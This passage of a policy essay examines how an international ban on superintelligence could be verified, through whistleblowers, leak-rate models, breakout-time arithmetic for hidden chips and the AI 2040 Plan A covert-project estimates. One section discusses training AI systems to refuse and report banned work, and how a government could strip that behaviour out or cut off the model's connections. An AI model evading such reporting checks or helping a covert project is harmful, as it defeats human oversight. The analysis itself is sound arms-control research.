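China has no comparable law for AI employees. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let users report violations to Chinese authorities, but they don't help an engineer who wants to tell an international body about a state project. China's counter-espionage law, which the government widened in 2023 to cover any documents or data related to national security, could make that disclosure a serious crime. China would have to change this law before it could honour a treaty like the MIRI draft, and other governments with broad official secrets laws would have to change theirs.

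A ban would close part of the legal gap by making unregistered clusters illegal. Anyone who reported one would then be reporting a crime, which most whistleblower laws already cover. Whistleblowing is another reason to write precise rules, because a technician can count chips, but hardly any employee could say whether a model "could lead to" superintelligence.

### Pasechnik, Vanunu and the AI insiders

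Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Leningrad institute that belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the Soviet Union had been building up since the mid-1970s to develop biological weapons. The programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, about 14 years after the treaty took effect. He revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

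Pasechnik told The Spectator (1993) that he had left because the work disgusted him and he wanted to help stop it. The Guardian (2001) reports that for a long time he did not know that his work violated the treaty. AI researchers could easily be in the same position, because a manager can describe a banned training method as a medical project and show each team only its own part.

His information didn't stop the programme quickly. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) traces the official response through internal Soviet documents. The British and American ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts first visited the sites in January 1991, 15 months after the defection, and left more suspicious than before.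 President Yeltsin admitted the programme only in April 1992. In *Biohazard*, Alibek recalls fleeing to the United States with his family that year, after 17 years inside Biopreparat, and giving American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme.

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, secretly photographed the plant and gave the pictures to the Sunday Times. In October 1986, the newspaper's experts estimated from his evidence that Israel had material for 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. Israel had probably built its first bombs almost 20 years earlier. Before the article appeared, Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and shipped him to Israel, where he served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel kept its weapons and did not admit to having them. It had never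 joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no treaty body had the authority to act on his evidence.

AI company insiders have spoken up much sooner, but so far they have mostly revealed how their employers treat critics and risks. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter against such agreements. They pointed out that whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them came from activities that were still legal.

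Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Later that year, an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears about AI. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites reports that this resignation did much to motivate a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. These cases show that insiders will accept large personal losses and can influence politics within months. Neither person exposed a hidden training run or faced the treatment Vanunu did.

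### A simple leak model

The number of people in a project has a large effect on its chance of staying secret. Suppose each of N people has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within t years is then:

chance of a leak = 1 − exp(−p × N × t)

p is hard to estimate. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated it from three exposed scandals: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave values of p from about 4 to 245 in a million per year. Grimes deliberately kept these estimates low by counting far more people than probably knew the secret, including all 30,000 employees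 of the National Security Agency.

The Soviet programme gives another rough leak rate. The Federation of American Scientists says that between 1,000 and 2,000 Biopreparat scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. If 1,500 people knew enough to expose the programme, they kept the secret for about 21,000 person-years before Pasechnik left. That is one decisive leak at a rate of about 48 in a million per person per year. The table applies these rates to projects lasting five years. Its middle group size is the number of people OpenAI named as contributors to GPT-4.

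| Yearly chance that one person leaks | Basis | 50 people | 287 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | Grimes, lowest estimate | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 48 in a million | Soviet biological programme | 1% | 7% | 21% |
| 245 in a million | Grimes, highest estimate | 6% | 30% | 71% |
| 1,000 in a million | Assumed, with strong incentives to report | 22% | 76% | 99% |

For the bottom right figure, Grimes's own formula gives 96 per cent instead of 99, because it caps expected leaks at one a year. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) changed the equations for groups whose size varies over time but did not change the results for groups of constant size. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) then applied the corrected model to growing groups.

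A covert AI project would probably grow. If it expanded steadily from 50 people to 1,000 over five years, and each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak would be 93 per cent over the whole period but only 13 per cent in the first year. Inspectors would be most likely to hear about the project once it was large.

All of these estimates come from secrets that got out. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* objects that nobody knows how many conspiracies succeed, so exposed cases can't show that most conspiracies fail. People's decisions aren't independent, since one arrest can silence a whole laboratory and one resignation can encourage others. The model also treats any leak as fatal to the project, yet the Soviet programme continued after Pasechnik's leak.

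The table still helps in judging policy. Rewards, asylum and safe channels can raise p, but they have to raise it enormously to catch a project of 50 people. A government can respond by keeping the group small, though this will usually slow the project.

### Closed societies

Rotblat accepted the general view that citizens' reporting would be ineffective under a dictatorship, but thought the view deserved a closer look. If a country like Saddam Hussein's Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would assume that it wanted the bomb and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to admit international monitoring offices, where citizens could report violations. A few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

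This discourages refusal, but it doesn't make an office in Baghdad safe to enter, because the police can photograph everyone who goes in. In 1992, during a freer period in Russia, the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that the country had secretly developed the Novichok nerve agents. The government arrested him, and the prime minister signed a secret retroactive decree criminalizing what he had said. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1994 after an international outcry. An engineer who reported a violation in a stricter state could expect harsher treatment.

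The Soviet defectors talked only after leaving the country, and Pasechnik was able to leave because his job let him travel. A government that has learned from his case would keep its key AI researchers at home. A treaty could therefore guarantee researchers a right to travel and make it a violation to stop them from meeting inspectors abroad. If a state then kept its key researchers from leaving, other parties would have grounds for suspicion even if nobody talked.

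### False reports and planted informants

A reporting system can also fail by receiving too many reports. Rotblat worried that a government planning to cheat might flood the system with false alarms to discredit it. The MIRI draft would be vulnerable to this because it allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If inspectors received 1,000 equally plausible reports, five of them true, and followed up 20 at random, they would have about a one in ten chance of reaching a real violation. AI makes such a flood easier to produce, since a model can write thousands of convincing letters from imaginary employees.

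Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports, checked the backgrounds of informants who gave their names and punished deliberate lies. But the MIRI draft, the British bill and Scher all provide for anonymity, because a named informant in a closed society may be imprisoned. A reasonable compromise is to judge anonymous reports by how easily inspectors can check them. Inspectors can compare a chip's serial number or a photograph of a server room with the register, but they have little to check if the report only claims that someone has invented a better training method.

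Rewards and asylum can also attract false reports. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. The US government used his story in its case for the 2003 Iraq war, and in 2011 he admitted making it up. German intelligence had questioned him but had not let American officers interview him in time to test his account. An inspectorate should therefore let more than one party question an important source, and pay rewards only after confirming the information.

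A state might also plant an informant to vouch for its compliance, accuse a rival or find out what inspectors already know. Too much suspicion does harm as well. The CIA held Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet officer who defected in 1964, in harsh confinement for more than three years because some of its staff thought he was a plant. It later concluded that he was genuine. Potential defectors would have noticed how he was treated.

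### Projects staffed mostly by AI

Automation would make leaks much less likely. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, a project that replaced 1,000 staff with ten people and many copies of a model would cut its five-year chance of exposure from 99 per cent to 5 per cent. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain, including leaders and the workers who build and maintain data centres. Maintenance workers may know little about the software, but they can still report an undeclared building full of chips.

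Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of "AI whistleblowers". A treaty could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse banned work and try to report it. Scher and Thiergart suggest a related agreement that models will not help anyone violate international treaties. Inspectors could check compliance by re-running parts of the training.

A government could retrain the model to remove this behaviour, or download an open model that never had it. It could also run the project on computers with no outside connection, so that the model couldn't send a report. Baker and colleagues answer that removing the behaviour would require human help, and those people could talk. But a handful of trusted engineers might be able to remove it in a few weeks, and according to the leak model, a group that small is unlikely to be caught. Inspectors would also have to deal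 with models that report innocent people by mistake, and companies would be reluctant to use an AI engineer that might send their secrets to a foreign inspectorate.

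## Judging whether a violation would be found in time

No inspectorate can promise to catch every violation, so governments considering a ban have to decide which violations they could miss and still be safe. American officials debated this for decades in connection with missile treaties, and nuclear inspectors work with set quantities of material and deadlines for detecting its diversion. Both approaches require estimating how long a violator would take to succeed, which nobody can do with much confidence for superintelligence.

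### Adequate verification and the demand for certainty

The Nixon and Carter administrations wanted "adequate" verification of their arms treaties with the Soviet Union. Ronald Reagan's officials thought that word too lenient and promised "effective" verification. In 1988, when the Senate was considering a treaty to ban intermediate-range missiles, Reagan's arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, said this meant that if the Soviet Union exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect it early enough to respond effectively and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. This was close to what earlier officials had meant by "adequate."

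Nitze's standard tolerates small violations. It also makes the value of an inspection depend on how fast the violator can move and how other states can respond. Even a week may be too long to find a violation, but a delay of three years may be harmless if the violator needs ten years to benefit.

Some senators wanted far more certainty. The Soviet Union had declared about 650 SS-20 missiles, but some American analysts suspected it had hundreds more. Opponents argued that a treaty was worthless if the Soviet Union could hide missiles. Supporters answered that hidden missiles would lose their value, because crews couldn't test or practise with them without attracting attention. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

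A hidden AI model would stay useful for longer than a hidden missile, because its owner could test it indoors every day. Advocates of a ban fear even a single violation, so they have good reason to sympathise with the stricter senators. But no agreement could make detection certain, and without an agreement developers could build superintelligence openly.

Nitze's standard is also harder to meet for AI because an effective response has to stop the violator. If the Soviet Union had kept its missiles, the United States could have deployed its own again. A state that answered a secret superintelligence project by starting another would add to the danger.

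### How nuclear inspectors set quantities and deadlines

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

The deadlines depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment. These goals are compromises, and even one month could be too slow, because the agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources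 Defense Council argued in 1995 that a skilled weapons designer would need much less material than the official quantities.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied the same reasoning to a whole programme. Negotiators defined breakout time as the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, they estimated it at two to three months, and they wanted it to be at least a year.

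Negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal could calculate the effect of each limit. Making enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 "separative work units", a measure of enrichment effort. The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of its older centrifuges, each of which did a little under one unit a year, so a bomb's worth would take about a year. A 300 kg cap on Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium kept it from shortening that time much by starting with partly enriched material.

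Under the deal's dispute procedures, Iran could delay access to a suspicious site for up to 24 days, and another party could bring back UN sanctions in about 30 days. If both procedures took the maximum time, about ten months of the year would remain for pressure or military action.

The breakout-time calculation did not keep the United States in the Iran nuclear deal. It withdrew in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran then expanded enrichment, and in February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days.

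### The same calculation for hidden chips

The Iran deal met a condition that any ban on superintelligence would also have to meet:

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to respond

A state that hid 500,000 H100-equivalents, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 58 days. A project with 5,000 of these chips would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest training runs of 2025.

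If other states have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a project in any month, the chance that they discover it within m months is:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.95^m

They would have about a 10 per cent chance of catching the larger project before it finished, and about a 62 per cent chance of catching the smaller one. But they would also need time to act. If deciding and responding took six months, they would have to find the smaller project within its first 13 months, and would have a 49 per cent chance of doing so. They could stop the larger project only by finding it before training began.

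Assuming an equal monthly chance of discovery understates the inspectors' chance of finding the larger project, because 500,000 chips are much easier to find than 5,000. But the larger project's monthly chance of discovery would have to be about 40 per cent, eight times as high, for its total risk to match the smaller project's. The larger project would also take time to build. If its sponsor spent a year collecting chips and preparing the site, even a 5 per cent monthly chance would add up to about 51 per cent by the end of training. The best time to stop a large project is therefore while its sponsor is still assembling it.

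A state could also violate the ban openly by expelling the inspectors and training on chips it had already declared. Five million H100-equivalents would reach 10^27 FLOP in about six days. Other governments would know at once but would have almost no time to respond, so a treaty that left that many chips running would need a way to disable them immediately.

### Why AI has no significant quantity

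These calculations assume that 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP is the amount that matters, but nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence. Breakout time depends greatly on that amount, even if training methods stay the same.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Time to 10^28 FLOP | Time to 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 19 months | 16 years | 159 years | 1,585 years |
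| 50,000 | 58 days | 19 months | 16 years | 159 years |
| 500,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 19 months | 16 years |
| 1.5 million | 2 days | 19 days | 6 months | 5 years |

Other states would have 19 months to find 50,000 hidden chips if superintelligence needed 10^27 FLOP, and decades if it needed 10^29. The runs of 2025 did not produce superintelligence, so the requirement with that year's methods was presumably above 10^26, but those runs don't show how far above.

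The IAEA's definition doesn't help, because it covers any amount from which a bomb might be possible, and the same wording applied to AI could cover very little computing. In comments on *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a reader assumes that a human brain does about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of one H100. On that assumption, 1.5 million hidden chips could match more than a million brains, and the reader asks what would stop a secret project from simulating one at high speed. In the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a reply to a similar question says that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. That is reasonable evidence that the problem is hard, but inspectors can't use it to set a safe limit on hidden computing.

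Governments could still agree on a number, as they did for plutonium. The MIRI draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP is best understood as a safety margin, since 5,000 chips could pass that limit in six days. If 10^24 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, no inspectorate could act in time. If the dangerous amount were 10^26, the same project would need 19 months, during which inspectors could find it. Whether the treaty's verification is adequate therefore depends on how far the legal limit is below the dangerous amount, and the dangerous amount is unknown.

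### What shortens breakout time

A violator can start from the AI that already exists when the treaty is signed. If a treaty had been signed in 2020, a covert project would have needed years of work to reach today's models. If one were signed now, the project could begin with models whose weights are published and which can already write most of a developer's code. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team behind the plan says that covert projects would be "much more worrying" if a deal began after AI could do all the programming in AI research. The team would prefer the deal to start at least a year before that point.

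Leaked methods shorten the work further. RAND warns that stolen algorithmic insights could compress years of AI progress. Its analysts cite a threefold gain in efficiency each year, so methods worth three years of progress would cut the compute a project needs by a factor of 27. The 5,000-chip project could then do in three weeks what would otherwise take 19 months.

Stolen weights would let a project skip most of the training. If a thief took an unfinished model that had already been through 90 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP training run, 5,000 chips could complete the run in under two months. A treaty that froze development would leave many half-finished and unreleased models on company servers, so states would have to guard or destroy those too.

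AI-run research would speed up the search for better methods, though not the training itself. A covert project could run existing models on its hidden chips for this research, but that would leave fewer chips for training. It might instead try to use the much larger supply of legal models, but inspectors monitoring the use of those models might notice.

These advantages multiply, so if stolen weights and leaked methods each cut the compute a project needed by a factor of ten, it would need only a hundredth as much. An estimate of breakout time that ignored either could be wrong by years, and the other parties might not know that a theft had happened.

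### The covert-project analysis for AI 2040

The most detailed public attempt to estimate these times accompanies "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario published on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The plan is a slowdown, not a permanent ban. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause training while they install monitoring equipment, and then allow supervised progress until AI matches the best human experts in 2035. They pause again to work on safety, and cautious development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

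The analysis, with modelling led by Brendan Halstead, examines how far China could get by cheating. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China and the United States act competently. A passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover the project later.

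| Question | The team's estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute that China could hide | 0.1 to 1.4 per cent |
| Hidden compute compared with what leading companies had before the deal | About 30 times less |
| Chance that a covert project surpasses top human experts undetected before 2040 | About 10 per cent |
| Chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then | About 50 per cent |

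Every row except the top one comes from a team member's reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. In one branch of the scenario, China builds a secret project under a hydroelectric dam. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them doing AI research. It is slow because legal developers have far more chips, and because the plan favours bigger training runs over new algorithms, which a secret project could copy.

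Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives a simpler version in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a state using the rest would need "north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. Hamamoto points out that in the scenario itself, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, likewise estimated that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in data centres that states could declare, and argued that a covert project couldn't keep pace.

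If the estimated breakout time of a decade is right, inspectors could miss a project for years and still stop it. At a 5 per cent monthly chance of discovery, a ten-year project would escape detection about once in 470 attempts. The team puts the chance of covert success much higher, at 10 per cent, presumably because some secret projects would be unusually well hidden or fast.

Assuming that China starts only a year early favors the plan. A government with several years to prepare could build better hiding places and train more technicians, although the chips already smuggled into China will be old by 2029 and American investigators may know where many of them are. Assuming competent American enforcement is also optimistic, given how much smuggling succeeded under export controls. The team admits "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects, says its members had different intuitions,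 and wants others to improve the analysis.

The results also don't transfer directly to a ban. Under Plan A, everyone has increasingly capable legal AI, so a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain its owner little. If a ban froze legal models at today's level, the same project would gain its owner more, because it could overtake everyone else. But it would probably take longer to succeed, since it would start from weaker models and, with legal research stopped, have fewer new methods to steal.

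Other critics focus on the deal itself. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario team puts the chance of Plan A happening at only 3 to 15 per cent, and estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. This criticism doesn't refute the estimates of hidden compute, but by the team's own numbers the deal is about five times as likely to collapse or become seriously impaired as a secret project is to succeed.

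A collapse of the deal would be more dangerous if the parties had kept building chips while it held. Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder", because the parties could switch chips that the deal had kept away from dangerous research to that research within days. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a variant that would limit compute more and algorithms less, and says it would also be easier to enforce. A member of the team replied that this could help covert projects, since algorithms, unlike chips, spread to them. A ban on making new AI chips would address much of the danger from a collapse, though existing chips would still allow a quick open breakout.

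### Deciding what to do about a violation

The strategist Fred Iklé argued in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" that a potential violator fears the reaction more than the discovery. Governments have usually reacted slowly. An opposition group exposed Iran's Natanz plant in August 2002. The IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the plant was exposed.

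In 1983, American satellites spotted a Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty on missile defences. The six-year dispute did little harm because the radar was still unfinished, but a hidden training run could finish many times over in that time.

Evidence about AI would also be harder to interpret than radar data. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* draws a contrast with nuclear deterrence, in which each side has radar that can detect incoming missiles and knows that the other side has it too. The equivalent for AI would be a panel of experts, who often disagree, reaching a consensus that something dangerous might have begun. Even missile warnings can be wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly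 judged it a false alarm. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, but nobody has enough experience of superintelligence to make a similar judgement.

The same critic complains that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout over the phone until China gives way. The critic asks whether the plan is to have a Cuban Missile Crisis at regular intervals. A member of the team answered that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited more structured proposals. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* adds that officials under pressure may explain away evidence that embarrasses them, however good the monitoring is.

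Once governments agree that a violation has occurred, they can use sanctions, sabotage or force. Sanctions are slow. The European Union agreed to stop buying Iranian oil in January 2012, and Iran accepted an interim nuclear deal 22 months later, in November 2013. The 5,000-chip project would have finished its training in that time. Cutting off spare parts and new chips could work sooner, because large clusters need constant repair, but a careful violator would have stockpiled both.

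Sabotage can be faster, and the attacker can deny it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran replaced them within months. An attacker might similarly corrupt a training run without its owners noticing for weeks. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage already discourages any one country from racing ahead. But the attacker has to know where the chips are and probably needs a way into a network that a covert project would have disconnected from the internet.

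An attack can destroy a data centre in minutes, but it may drive the rest of the programme into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a much larger, secret enrichment programme. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Someone could remove a model's weights from a data centre before an attack far more easily than they could move that uranium.

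Because attacking a nuclear power is difficult, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Hamamoto, the scenario has China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each could seize or destroy the other's chips without striking the other's homeland. This could deter an open breakout, but it does nothing about hidden chips, which a cheating state would keep at home. It also creates a new way to start a crisis. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might trigger the destruction for an economic advantage unrelated to safety.

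#### False alarms

The IAEA usually designs its statistical tests so that an innocent state has no more than a 5 per cent chance of triggering an alarm. Suppose an AI inspectorate applied a similar test to 200 suspicious sites in a year, one of which hid a real project. If the test also caught real projects 90 per cent of the time, inspectors would expect about ten false alarms, and the chance that any given alarm came from the guilty site would be only 8 per cent.

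A government could reasonably respond to those odds by demanding a visit, and then asking the owner to switch off the chips while inspectors look for other evidence. Both steps would do little harm to an innocent owner and can be reversed. Sanctions would need stronger evidence, and bombing the building would need evidence from several independent sources.

But every step uses up breakout time. A 24-hour inspection followed by two months of argument would be tolerable if a project needed ten years, but far too slow if it needed 58 days. If governments responded faster and on weaker evidence, they would punish more innocent states, which would then have less reason to stay in the treaty. Better detection tools and fewer hidden chips would ease this trade-off between speed and accuracy. A treaty could also require an accused state to shut down the suspect site before disputing the accusation,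 with compensation if inspectors found nothing.

### Would fear of the technology stop states from cheating?

A government deciding whether to cheat has to compare what it could gain with what it could lose. In a simple model, cheating pays if:

chance of success × gain > chance of getting caught × penalty

If the chance of success is 10 per cent and the chance of getting caught is 60 per cent, a violation is worthwhile only if the gain is more than six times the penalty. A leader who expected superintelligence to bring permanent world dominance might think the gain was that large.

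Advocates of a ban argue that shared fear changes this calculation. Unlike a hidden nuclear bomb, which protects its owner, a superintelligence that nobody can control would endanger its owner as much as anyone else. Leaders who feared this enough to sign an intrusive treaty would presumably be too afraid to build the system in secret.

This works best against a project that aims for superintelligence. A cheating state could plan to stop earlier, with a model that was excellent at hacking or weapons design but still seemed controllable. Greater fear might lead both sides to agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain by going slightly above it. States do keep agreements they would gain from breaking, because they value their reputation or because their own officials object to cheating. They are more likely to do so if they wanted the treaty to begin with.

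China may want an agreement less than American advocates expect. Plan A assumes that China would accept because it was losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at about eight months. It doubts that China, which leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, would decide that it needed one of the most invasive agreements in history to survive. If China signed mainly because of American pressure, the argument from shared fear would be much weaker.

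The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project isn't worth attempting if its chance of success is below 10 per cent. A reader of its blog objects that China would benefit anyway, because the deal would slow the United States down. That is a good reason for China to sign, but it would get the same benefit by complying. Cheating adds a small chance of victory and a much larger chance of losing the deal, so the slowdown is a reason for China to comply. The objection is stronger if China expects the deal to collapse soon, since a covert project would then give it a head start in the race that followed.

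American leaders would face the same temptations. The United States has more chips, more experienced researchers and the strongest models, so an American covert project could probably move faster than a Chinese one. Most published analysis of cheating comes from American groups and focuses on China, and Chinese negotiators would want the same analysis of the United States.

### Whether partial restraint is worth having

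A ban could fail Nitze's test and still do some good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2026 that partial restraint on AI development has value, so failing to stop every project is not by itself a reason to give up on restraint. The relevant comparison for verification is then between an imperfect treaty and whatever would happen without one.

Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, has made that comparison for Plan A. Hamamoto reports that Lifland's median estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI is 72 per cent if the United States attempts Plan A from early 2029 and 25 per cent if companies race at nearly full speed. Lifland favours the plan and has little confidence in the exact figures. Still, a treaty with a one in ten chance of missing a successful violation would be well worth having if the race it replaced were three times as likely to end in disaster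 as the treaty. Someone who thinks a race would probably go well would reach the opposite conclusion from the same inspection data.

Another comment on the AI Futures Project's blog describes a bargain in which the United States would use some of its lead for several years of safety research, knowing that China would cheat in small ways and eventually withdraw. On this view, inspectors have to keep secret projects small enough, for long enough, to give the research a chance to succeed, but they don't have to guarantee that nobody ever builds superintelligence.

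Partial restraint can also make matters worse. If honest developers stop and a dishonest one continues, the developer least willing to follow rules takes the lead. Small violations matter more when a ban holds everyone at the same level than when the honest side is far ahead, as it would be for some years under Plan A. A government might also trust a weak inspectorate too much and cut back its own intelligence work.

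People disagree for similar reasons about how long a deal should last. Alexander thinks a deal that only stopped progress would probably fall apart, and would want states to get what they need from it within a decade or two. One reason is that a dangerous model needs less and less hardware. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons lasted until 2026, but Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, and the Iran deal survived little more than two years after it took effect. A ban on superintelligence that lasted eight years would give safety researchers eight more years than a race would, provided governments paid for the research and did not let chips pile up in the meantime.
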